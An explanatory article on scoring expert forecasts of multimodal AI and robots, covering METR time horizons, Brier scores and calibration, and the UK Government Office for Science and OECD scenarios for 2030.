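# How accurate expert forecasts of multimodal AI and robots have been

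## What the forecasts cover and how their accuracy is measured

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are statements about what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Many concern abilities beyond text, such as recognising objects, transcribing speech, generating video, operating a computer, driving or folding laundry. Governments use them to plan, and safety researchers use them to judge how much time they have. Enough of the dates have passed to compare the forecasts with events, and those who have done so disagree about how accurate the forecasts were. Some find that experts have been about right. Others find that experts expect digital progress later than it happens, or progress in robots sooner. Government foresight teams say their scenarios are not predictions.

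A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. With Google's Gemini, for example, a user can upload a video of a lecture and ask in writing what the speaker drew on the board. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or a driverless car. The software in a Waymo taxi combines signals from cameras, radar and laser sensors to steer the car through traffic.

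### Scenarios, probabilities and trends

People use the word "forecast" loosely for three products that need different checks.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. Government foresight offices and the OECD write scenarios in sets. They first pick out critical uncertainties, which are factors they judge both important and hard to predict, such as how fast AI improves or how widely firms adopt it. They then combine different outcomes of these factors into a few contrasting stories. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios and the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) contains four, all without probabilities.

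A probability forecast states how likely an event is to happen by a given date, or the date by which it is as likely as not to have happened. These forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers and from forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and the organisers rank them once the answers are known. (Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments.) The event is often a milestone, which is the first time AI achieves a described task. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in how many years each of 32 tasks would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. For assembling any LEGO set, the typical answers were 5, 10 and 15 years. The 50% year is called the forecast's median.

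The wording of a question can change the forecast. AI Impacts asked for forecasts both as years for fixed probabilities and as probabilities for fixed years. When asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance of AI writing a top-forty song, respondents typically said ten years. When asked for the chance within ten years, they typically said 27.5%. Levermore (2023), who later checked the survey against events, compared the two wordings on ten tasks. Asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five tasks, the same for three and earlier for two.

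A trend extrapolation takes a quantity measured over several years and projects the trend forward. Independent analysts and the organisations that test AI models publish many of these. Scenario writers also use them. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, used extrapolations to make their scenarios more concrete.

### The Delphi method

Some expert surveys use the Delphi method, which runs in rounds. Each expert answers alone and anonymously. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts may revise their own. The rounds stop when the answers settle or after a set number. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the method early in the Cold War to forecast how technology would change warfare, and named it after the Greek oracle.

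Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful panellist from swaying the others, and sharing reasons lets experts learn something that only one colleague knew. But the answers tend to converge whether or not the group is right. If the whole panel has the same gap in knowledge (say, vision researchers who know little about motors and grippers), further rounds may only make it more confident.

### The time horizon

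Much recent extrapolation is based on one measure, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them, or estimates the time where it has no reliable measurement. It runs the AI model on each task six times, then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success as a function of human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the model usually finishes the ones it can do several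 times faster. The 50% is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the first rate and about tenfold at the second, so forecasts depend heavily on which period's trend is extended.

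A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, shows how an extrapolation differs from a probability forecast. In January 2026 the longest horizon on METR's list was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so extrapolating the trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by the end of December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she raised this to 24 hours for her median because recent growth might have been faster. She also gave a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40, so her forecast could be scored.

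Forecasts that extrapolate time horizons are subject to the measure's weaknesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The horizons themselves, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings were systematically wrong. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains,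 but with horizons of quite different lengths, so a horizon of a full working day in software can't be used to predict when a robot will be able to tidy a kitchen.

### The Brier score

The usual way to grade probability forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters would play whatever scoring system their employer used, and looked for one that gave them no reason to. In its modern form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

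Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means total confidence in the wrong answer every time. (Brier's own version also counted the gap for "no rain", so his scores are double the modern ones.)

This worked example uses three tasks from the 2016 survey. The probabilities come from the typical answers for five and a half years after the survey, and the outcomes are Levermore's judgements from February 2023.

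| Task | Probability | Achieved? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a video from a photograph | 0.10 | Yes | (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| Fold laundry as well as a human | 0.50 | No | (0.50 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 0.10 | No | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.07, and a third of that is about 0.36. Most of it comes from the video task, because squaring punishes a confident miss far more than a hedge. (Three tasks are of course too few to grade anyone.)

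A forecaster who answers 50% to every question has a gap of 0.5 each time, and so scores 0.5², or 0.25. This is the standard reference point, since anyone who scores worse than 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time. Picking probabilities at random gives a score of about 0.33.

A stricter comparison is with a forecast that always gives the base rate, the share of such events that actually happen. In Brier's example, it rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% each time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The real forecasts scored just under 0.10. A constant forecast at the base rate b scores b × (1 − b), which is below 0.25 unless exactly half the events happen. A score of 0.22 is therefore better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but it may still show no skill at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Nobody knows the base rate in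 advance. Brier pointed forecasters to climate records, but AI has no comparable record of past milestones.

As Brier intended, forecasters also get their lowest, and so best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. Stating a probability q while believing p adds (q − p)² to the expected score.

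### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for the other probabilities she gives. Researchers check this by grouping forecasts by stated probability and counting how many in each group came true. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probabilities he gives.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains three days in ten, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Useful forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, and the events still happen at the stated rate.

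Measuring calibration also requires many forecasts, and AI surveys offer few. When Levermore checked the 2016 survey, only seven of its 32 tasks had a forecast probability of 50% by that date, and one had a probability of 90%. If seven independent events each have a true chance of 50%, two to five of them will happen 87.5% of the time. A count of two could therefore easily be luck, though it would look like serious overconfidence. AI milestones are also not independent, since one advance in training methods can bring several at once, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

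### Forecasts that are not yet due

In 2016, the typical respondent gave AI a 50% chance of being able to assemble LEGO by 2026, but only a 10% chance by 2021. The forecast had therefore not failed when no AI could do it in 2021, since the respondent had considered that outcome 90% likely.

Her statement about year five can still be scored, and the score is good: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. If the robot had arrived in year four, her score would have been 0.81. Scoring dates between the stated points requires interpolation. AI Impacts called a task feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, so Levermore, writing six and a half years after the survey, graded the forecasts for year 5.5. He rounded down to the last probability reached, which for LEGO is 10%, and noted that estimating the whole curve would be better. A straight line between year five and year ten gives 14%. Interpolating this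 way for the three tasks in the table changes the score from 0.36 to 0.34.

Scoring a forecast early tests only the probabilities it gave for the early years. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller within ten years, and the same 10% chance of proving and generating top theorems. Their medians were 30 years for the bestseller and 50 for the theorems, but a check at year ten would not capture that difference.

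Counting hits and misses before the forecast dates have passed can bias the results. We know immediately when a milestone arrives before its median forecast date, but we may have to wait years to learn that another is late. Counting only the milestones that have already happened therefore tends to make experts look too cautious. Scoring every question at the same date, including those where nothing has happened, avoids this.

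Cotra judged her January forecast early. By March 2026 a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she wrote that her numbers already felt much too conservative. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, which is above her median of 24 hours and within her range of 15 to 40 hours.

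### What one can check in a scenario

These calculations cannot be applied to scenarios without probabilities. Adding probabilities afterwards would not fully solve the problem, because Brier's method requires outcomes that exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to one. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its scenarios, and perhaps to pass from one into another, so an observer in 2030 may be unable to say which one came true.

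Readers can still check whether the outcome fell inside the range that the scenarios span. This test is weak if the range is wide. The four futures in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* run from a plateau near the level of 2025 to systems that broadly surpass humans, so almost any outcome short of a collapse would fall inside. The test is stricter when scenarios include numerical ratings of particular abilities. Hobbs and colleagues do this with the OECD's capability indicators, nine five-level scales of AI ability on which level 5 is roughly human. If every scenario in a set put robots at level 3 or below in 2030 and robots then reached level 4, the set would have missed. If two sets both contain the outcome, the narrower one is more informative.

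The stated assumptions can also be checked, often years before the end date. Hobbs and colleagues note that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and they treat the future supply of such inputs as a major uncertainty. Readers can check in 2028 whether that growth continued. Some assumptions also limit what counts as an error. The UK scenarios deliberately leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. If ministers intervene and a harm described in a scenario never appears, the scenario has not been proved wrong.

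## The UK government's case for scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science advises British ministers and officials on scientific evidence, and its foresight team writes scenarios for departments that have to plan years ahead. It has produced two sets about AI in 2030. The Office developed the 2023 edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in 2023, dated it January 2024 and published it in April 2025. It published the 2026 edition in June 2026. The Office deliberately left probabilities out of both editions and built them in the same way, so comparing them shows how well its approach worked over nearly three years of fast progress.

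### Planning for more than one future

The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A home insurer faces risk, because it can't tell which houses will burn down next year but can estimate from its records how many will. The Office argues that policymakers who deal with AI face deep uncertainty, meaning that they don't know the range of possible outcomes, let alone the odds, and can't resolve this by gathering more data or calculating probabilities. It therefore declines to estimate how likely each scenario is.

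It wants officials to stress-test their policies instead. They take a policy, such as a scheme to retrain office workers, and ask how it would fare in each of the five futures. They consider what would make it easier or harder to deliver, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change now for it to succeed in that future. A policy that would work in all five is resilient. If it would work in only one, the guidance in the 2023 edition tells officials to ask how confident they are of bringing that future about.

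The Office also recommends backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there. A third exercise adds a shock to a scenario. For example, officials assume that the big technology companies will always catch up with a rival that gets ahead, and then ask what happens if they don't.

These uses explain some choices that would be odd in a forecast. In 2023 the Office left out largely benign scenarios because they do little to test a policy. A reader who gave the five scenarios equal odds would therefore be too pessimistic. The 2026 edition is a little more balanced because it adds a scenario, Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms and most people keep their jobs.

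### How the Office built the 2023 scenarios

The Office worked quickly because the government wanted the material for the AI Safety Summit it was hosting in November 2023. Over 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed through workshops and peer review. The Office published some of the results that October in *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). "Frontier AI" is the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. According to a summary by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, the paper already had five scenarios, which covered capabilities, ownership and access, safety, use and geopolitics.

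The team first used desk research and workshops to list 27 sub-uncertainties, including whether computing power would run short, how the public would feel about AI, and whether AI would come to understand the physical world. It then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.

For each of the five axes, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. On access, for instance, a few big companies control the leading systems at one extreme, and start-ups and open-source developers compete at the other. Two outcomes on each axis give 32 combinations. The Office admitted that this was unrealistically binary, but it needed to reduce the possibilities to a manageable number.

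The team used morphological analysis, a technique for working out how factors with no natural numerical scale could combine. They compared each outcome with every outcome on the other axes. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations, so there are 40 pairings to judge. Rejecting one pairing removes eight of the 32 scenarios, because the other three axes have 2³ combinations. The experts thought, for example, that high capability fits best with tightly controlled access, because the strongest systems need the most money and computing power. They thought low capability fits better with open access, because slow progress gives open-source developers time to catch up.

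Thirteen combinations remained. The experts voted on them, and the Office kept the five that the experts found sufficiently diverse and interesting. The team then restored the detail it had removed. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis, wrote a story about 2030, and added a few "turning points" in 2025 that could have led there.

The vote therefore did not measure which futures the experts expected. One of the winning scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, has the top score for both capability and open access, although the experts had found high capability more coherent with controlled access. A forecaster might have left this scenario out, but it is valuable for a stress test because it exposes any regulation that works only if a handful of large companies own all the powerful systems.

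### Multimodal AI and robots in the 2023 edition

When the experts met, the leading models worked mainly with text. GPT-4 was the first of OpenAI's GPT models that could also respond to images. The Government Office for Science expected models to become more multimodal, to some extent, in all five scenarios. It was less sure how good they would become at vision, because nobody knew whether their abilities would keep growing with the size of multimodal datasets.

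The Office called understanding the physical world a key outstanding challenge. The best evidence of progress was RT-2, a Google DeepMind system that could recognise and move some objects when prompted. The Office noted that to help design a factory process, an AI system would also have to apply concepts such as space, time and gravity and understand how objects affect each other. Some experts suggested that training on images and video could speed up progress.

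The scenarios vary widely on both multimodal AI and robots. In AI "Wild West", anyone in 2030 can make long, high-quality videos that are almost impossible to tell from human work. In AI Disappoints, systems still struggle with high-quality video and multi-step reasoning. For robots, the clearest guide is the level of automation that the Office assumed in each scenario, which it derived from the stories rather than from any quantitative study.

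| 2023 scenario | Capability score | Automation of cognitive tasks | Automation of physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Medium | Low |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Medium high | Medium high |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | High | Medium low |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | High | Medium |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Medium | Low |

The scenarios with more capable AI do not always have more physical automation. AI Disrupts the Workforce has the most, with fairly narrow AI running robots and driverless vehicles and putting people out of work in taxis, freight and accounting. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, software agents are highly capable but automate little physical work. Officials could therefore test a policy against both strong software with few robots and capable robots without general intelligence.

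### What counted as slow progress in 2023 and in 2026

The ends of the capability axis show what the Office thought were the slowest and fastest plausible outcomes for 2030.

| Edition | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gradual improvement in generative AI; "call and response" with human oversight; no self-improvement | Early artificial general intelligence (AGI); acts without human input, including in the physical world; improves itself and sets its own goals |
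| 2026 | Automates many digital tasks; struggles with longer, open-ended ones; not fully reliable; cannot drive breakthroughs alone or learn continuously after deployment | Outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities; learns from mistakes; produces breakthrough insights; coordinates with people and other AI |

"Call and response" means that a system answers a person's request and does nothing more until the next one. By 2026 the leading systems no longer fit this description. The Government Office for Science wrote that they had become agents, which plan and carry out longer tasks with minimal human intervention. It cited METR's estimate that the time horizon on software tasks had grown 180-fold, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. AI had passed the lowest outcome for 2030 more than three years early.

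The low end of the axis was already in doubt when the 2023 edition appeared, because Anthropic had released Claude Code, one of the agents that the Office later cited, two months earlier. The axis was a deliberate simplification, and the full AI Disappoints scenario does include semi-autonomous agents by 2030, although only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use them. Even so, the scenario as a whole described progress that was much too slow.

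In 2026 the Office replaced AI Disappoints with a scenario called Slow Burn, explaining that AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It also warned readers that its scores are relative to the present. A capability score of 1 in the 2026 edition means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so the same score means very different abilities in the two editions. For example, the successor to AI "Wild West" scores 1 on capability, down from 3 for the original, although its AI writes nearly all code and can run cyberattacks that last for weeks.

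AI may overtake the new low end almost as quickly as it overtook the old one. In the Office's scenario where progress slows, AI in 2030 can complete software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR's researchers reported a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, which is more than three working days. That figure is for a 50% success rate, and the scenario implies more reliable work, but the gap between them was small within six months of the scenario's publication.

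The middle of the range has a similar problem. The Office describes it as a continuation of current trends, with AI completing tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours, a little under four doublings from 12 hours. At seven months per doubling, the rate the Office cites, horizons would reach a month in spring 2028. At METR's more recent rate of 3.6 months, they would reach it in spring 2027. On this measure, a month-long horizon in 2030 would mean that progress had slowed, though "or longer" allows for much longer tasks. The Office knew that time horizons come mostly from software work and did not simply extrapolate them.

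### Robots in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition also has five scenarios, but the Government Office for Science groups them into three trajectories for AI capability, each with a sentence about robots.

| Trajectory to 2030 | Scenarios | Cognitive work | AI-guided robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Slow Burn; Open Frontier | AI outperforms people at a minority of tasks | Perform specific, repetitive tasks that need precision but little adaptability, in controlled settings such as factories |
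| Progress continues | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy | AI matches most people at most tasks | Perform some tasks in real-world settings, dealing with people and variable conditions; not widespread outside industry |
| Progress takes off | Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all tasks | Handle complex tasks in changing real-world settings, in many industries and roles |

(Some of this wording is close to that of the OECD's scenarios, whose lead author, Hamish Hobbs, was among the outside experts the Office consulted, so agreement between the two sets is weak evidence.)

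The range for robots starts much lower than the range for software. In the trajectory where progress slows, software in 2030 is still well ahead of anything available in 2026, but robots do repetitive, precise work in factories, which industrial robots already did. The Office evidently found it plausible that robots would barely advance in four years but did not find this plausible for software, which is a kind of forecast even though it has no number.

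Robots and software also advance together in the 2026 scenarios, which they did not in the 2023 ones. No scenario now combines AI that outperforms experts at almost everything with robots still confined to factories. If 2030 turns out that way, the Office could describe it as a mix of Slow Burn and Take-Off, since it expects the real future to combine elements of different scenarios. But a department that tested its plans against each scenario in turn would not have tested them against that combination.

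The scenario about job losses also changed. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, the key breakthrough was AI's ability to act in the physical world through robots and vehicles. In Transformation Economy, which the Office names as the closest successor, most people who lose their jobs do cognitive work that could be done remotely. Displacement in manufacturing is growing, but employment in jobs with a large physical component is comparatively stable. The Office had thus moved robots later relative to software. Its summary of the changes between the editions does not mention this shift, and the only change it lists for Transformation Economy is a higher adoption score.

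In two of its five scenarios, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the Office expects large-scale automation of physical labour to keep lagging behind that of cognitive work, but thinks it "increasingly likely to arrive by 2040". That forecast depends on the unprecedented rate of scientific discovery that both scenarios assume, and the other three give no such date. The Office attributes the lag mostly to questions about use: who is liable for accidents, what safety standards apply, whether the public accepts the machines and whether they cost less than workers. Elsewhere it adds technical obstacles, including hardware limits and a shortage of data. In the near term it expects conventional robots, fixed or on wheels, to remain more common than humanoids.

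### Whether such scenarios can fail

An obvious complaint about this approach is that nothing could prove it wrong. If reality can mix all five scenarios, someone will be able to find whatever happens by 2030 somewhere in the set. Because the scenarios have no probabilities, they also can't receive a bad Brier score that someone would have to explain.

There is a practical difficulty too. Money spent on preparing for one future is usually not available for another, so officials have to decide how much each one matters. Suppose a department is choosing between two retraining schemes and rates how well each would work, out of ten, in the three trajectories. (The numbers are invented.)

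| Scheme | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for the current trend | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Flexible | 6 | 7 | 5 |

A stress test favours the flexible scheme, because its worst rating is 5 and the other's is 1. Let p be the probability that progress continues, and split the remainder equally between the other two scenarios. The first scheme then has an expected rating of 10p + 2.5(1 − p), and the flexible one 7p + 5.5(1 − p). The first is better on average whenever p is above 0.5, so an official comparing the averages needs to judge whether p is above or below 0.5, but doesn't need a precise value. If she chooses the flexible scheme, she is either assuming that p is below 0.5 or accepting a worse average to avoid the worst case.

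Users of the scenarios assign their own probabilities when the Government Office for Science gives none. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning, and the Office presents the department's work as a model for others. The department assumed high AI capability as its baseline and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That choice may well have been sensible, but it amounts to giving the two slow scenarios a probability close to zero without anyone having to defend the figure.

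In 2023, the Office asked 32 members of the public how plausible the scenarios were. They regarded "AI Disrupts the Workforce" as inevitable and disagreed about how plausible "AI Disappoints" was.

The Office also makes judgements of likelihood. In October 2023 it wrote that open-source models would "almost certainly" improve. In the 2023 edition it listed superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds all humans at all cognitive tasks, as a "wildcard" that was possible but not likely by 2030. In 2026 it wrote that AI would likely operate even more autonomously by the end of the decade. It added that its findings were not predictions, though a reader could reasonably take them as predictions without numerical probabilities.

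The Office rejects this complaint because it sees scenarios as a way for officials to find weaknesses in a policy. A weakness can be real even if the imagined future never arrives, just as a fire drill can reveal a locked exit in a building that never burns. Adding probabilities might also do harm. Some of the experts in 2023 thought that Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, in which a company launches a system that seems to be AGI, was implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for. If the Office had averaged their views into a probability of, say, 5%, busy officials might have skipped the scenario.

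This is a good reason to stress-test policies, but a weaker reason to leave out probabilities. A deeply uncertain expert can give a wide range, and the Office could have published the spread of its experts' estimates instead of an average. If those estimates ran from 1% to 40%, say, an official would see how divided the experts were and could still test her policy against every scenario.

The 2023 edition also shows that scenarios can turn out wrong if they are specific enough. AI passed the low end of the capability axis years early, so the Office rewrote the scenario. The full set of scenarios still covered the outcome, but this was a weak test because the set extended up to AGI.

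The turning points for 2025 are easier to check, and most of them did not happen:

- In AI Disappoints, an "AI bust" sets off a brief financial crisis. In fact, outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% that year, according to the 2026 edition. The Office moved the crash to 2028 in both of its new slow scenarios.
- In AI Disrupts the Workforce, shortages of data-centre capacity push developers towards narrow systems. The leading companies continued to build general ones, which by 2026 handled text, images, audio and video together.
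- In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a major architectural breakthrough ends worries that bigger models will stop improving. The nearest equivalent was reasoning models, which came from a new way of training and not from a new architecture.
- In AI "Wild West", authoritarian states' AI products go on sale worldwide at competitive prices. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a system in January 2025 that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs.

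The last of these supports the Office's case for using several futures. The AI "Wild West" scenario did not describe 2025 well overall, but a department that had worked through it would have thought about cheap foreign models before DeepSeek arrived. A department that planned only for the gradual progress in "AI Disappoints" would have had little warning of DeepSeek or agents.

Readers cannot tell from the two editions how wrong the Office was, because the published text is compatible with very different probabilities. If the Office had given a 10% chance that leading systems would still be limited to call and response in 2026, the squared gap between forecast and outcome would be 0.01, and the scenario would have been a reasonable precaution. If it had given a 70% chance, the squared gap would be 0.49, a serious error.

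The Office could fix much of this by attaching probabilities to single statements within the scenarios, since whole scenarios overlap too much to be scored. For example, it could give the probability that by the end of 2030 robots will be doing paid work among the public in at least a given number of British workplaces outside industry. Officials could go on stress-testing as before. If the Office changed its mind about robots between editions, as it seems to have done between 2023 and 2026, readers could see by how much.

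## The OECD's scenarios for vision and robots in 2030

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published AI scenarios in February 2026, four months before the second UK edition. Hobbs and colleagues wrote the scenarios and gave no probabilities either, but for each one they rated nine abilities and estimated the length of the tasks that AI would be able to complete in seven fields. Readers can therefore check part of the set before 2030 and see what the OECD team assumed about robots.

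### How the team built the scenarios

In early 2025, the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures planned a detailed study of future AI capabilities, according to a meeting summary from the OECD (2025). Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine experts, extrapolated trends and used foresight techniques such as horizon scanning (a search for early signs of change). They revised their drafts after the Expert Group reviewed them. The analysis uses information up to October 2025.

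The interviewees included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who have warned about the risks of AI, and Jonas Sandbrink of the UK's AI Security Institute. The team chose people for their knowledge of computer science, robotics or both. Only one of the nine, Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, holds a post specifically in robotics, so the panel had few specialists in the subject where forecasts differ most.

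The team asked the experts what peak performance they expected by 2030, whether different abilities would improve together, and when, if ever, AI with little or no human input would outperform people at most things. It published only a summary of the answers and usually wrote "some experts" without saying how many, so nobody can calculate the panel's median or Brier score.

The summary still contains a rough forecast. The performance the experts expected in 2030 matched two of the four scenarios, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, and they had little confidence that they could predict when particular capabilities would arrive.

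They also expected rapid progress in multimodality, with models getting better at taking in and generating combinations of text, images, video and sensor data. They expected slower progress in robotics because data was scarce and it was hard to connect what a model had learned to real objects and events (grounding), but they thought fast progress was still plausible. They disagreed about whether multimodal models with sensor data would come to understand the physical world or whether this would take new architectures.

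### The ratings for vision and robots

The OECD worked with more than 50 outside experts to develop its capability indicators, which compare AI with human abilities. The indicators are based on human psychology and meant to be clear to policymakers. The OECD planned to update the ratings as AI progressed.

Three of the nine scales matter most here. The vision scale rates how well AI interprets scenes as objects, backgrounds and tasks become more varied. The physical manipulation scale covers the range of movements, kinds of object, surroundings and time pressure. The robotic intelligence scale rates how well robots act independently in a natural environment, including how they deal with people, uncertainty and ethical questions. The table also shows problem solving for comparison.

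| Scenario for 2030 | Vision | Physical manipulation | Robotic intelligence | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 (actual rating) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Slows | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Progress Continues | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In the Progress Stalls scenario, robots manage only simple tasks, either in heavily controlled settings or in harder ones they have trained for at length. In Progress Slows, they take on increasingly complex tasks but mostly stay in places such as laboratories and warehouses. In Progress Continues, they do some complex work outside such places, including among people. In Progress Accelerates, they work in many industries but still largely lag behind humans in roles they weren't specially developed for.

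Robots improve somewhat in Progress Slows, but by less than one level on the OECD's five-level scale, so their ratings are the same as in Progress Stalls. If the OECD rates robots at level 2 in 2030, the rating alone will not show whether progress in robotics stalled or slowed. The experts' expectations spanned Progress Slows and Progress Continues, so the panel as a whole took no clear position on whether robots would be working outside controlled settings by 2030.

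A more speculative variant of Progress Accelerates puts robots at level 5, so no advance up to human equivalence would fall outside the set.

None of the nine scales specifically measures video generation, although multimodality was one of the areas where the experts expected rapid progress. Vision is also missing from the OECD's list of task lengths, so the OECD's only figure for vision in 2030 is the rating. Most of the task lengths came from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which found that a video's length is only weakly related to how hard it is for AI to answer questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating, METR estimated that its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, and concluded that a time horizon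 was the wrong measure.

### Task lengths in 2030

For each of the seven fields, Hobbs and colleagues projected the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete more than half the time by mid-2030. They measured length as the time a skilled person would need, as METR does for its time horizons. Four of the fields involve robots, vehicles, software or using a computer through its screen.

| Field | Starting length | Doubling time | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
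|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month | Over a month |

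The days and months in this table contain more hours than working days and months. The team stopped extrapolating at 43,830 minutes, which it called roughly one month. That is about 730 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. The figures for days fit the team's formulas only if a day has 24 hours, so the 24-day software task would take a person working full time over three months. Yet the team wrote in its description of the Progress Continues scenario that AI would do professional tasks that take a person roughly a month.

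The calculation for Progress Stalls is simple: the length doubles once and then stops growing. In Progress Continues, it goes on doubling at the observed rate. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If the first takes d months, the time for n doublings is a geometric series:

d + 1.3d + 1.3²d + … + 1.3ⁿ⁻¹d = d(1.3ⁿ − 1)/0.3

For simulated robotics, d is 6 and the starting length is 1.8 minutes.

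| Doublings | Months for the latest doubling | Months in total | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 minutes |
| 2 | 7.8 | 13.8 | 7.2 minutes |
| 3 | 10.1 | 23.9 | 14.4 minutes |
| 4 | 13.2 | 37.1 | 28.8 minutes |
| 5 | 17.1 | 54.3 | 57.6 minutes |
| 6 | 22.3 | 76.5 | 115.2 minutes |

Mid-2030 falls between the fifth and sixth doublings. Counting 64 months from about March 2025 reproduces the published figures. Solving 6(1.3ⁿ − 1)/0.3 = 64 gives n ≈ 5.5, and 1.8 × 2^5.5 is about 80 minutes, which the OECD team gives as one hour. Without the slowdown, 64/6, or about 10.7, doublings would bring the length to about 49 hours, or two days. The assumed 30% slowdown shortens the result by a factor of nearly 40.

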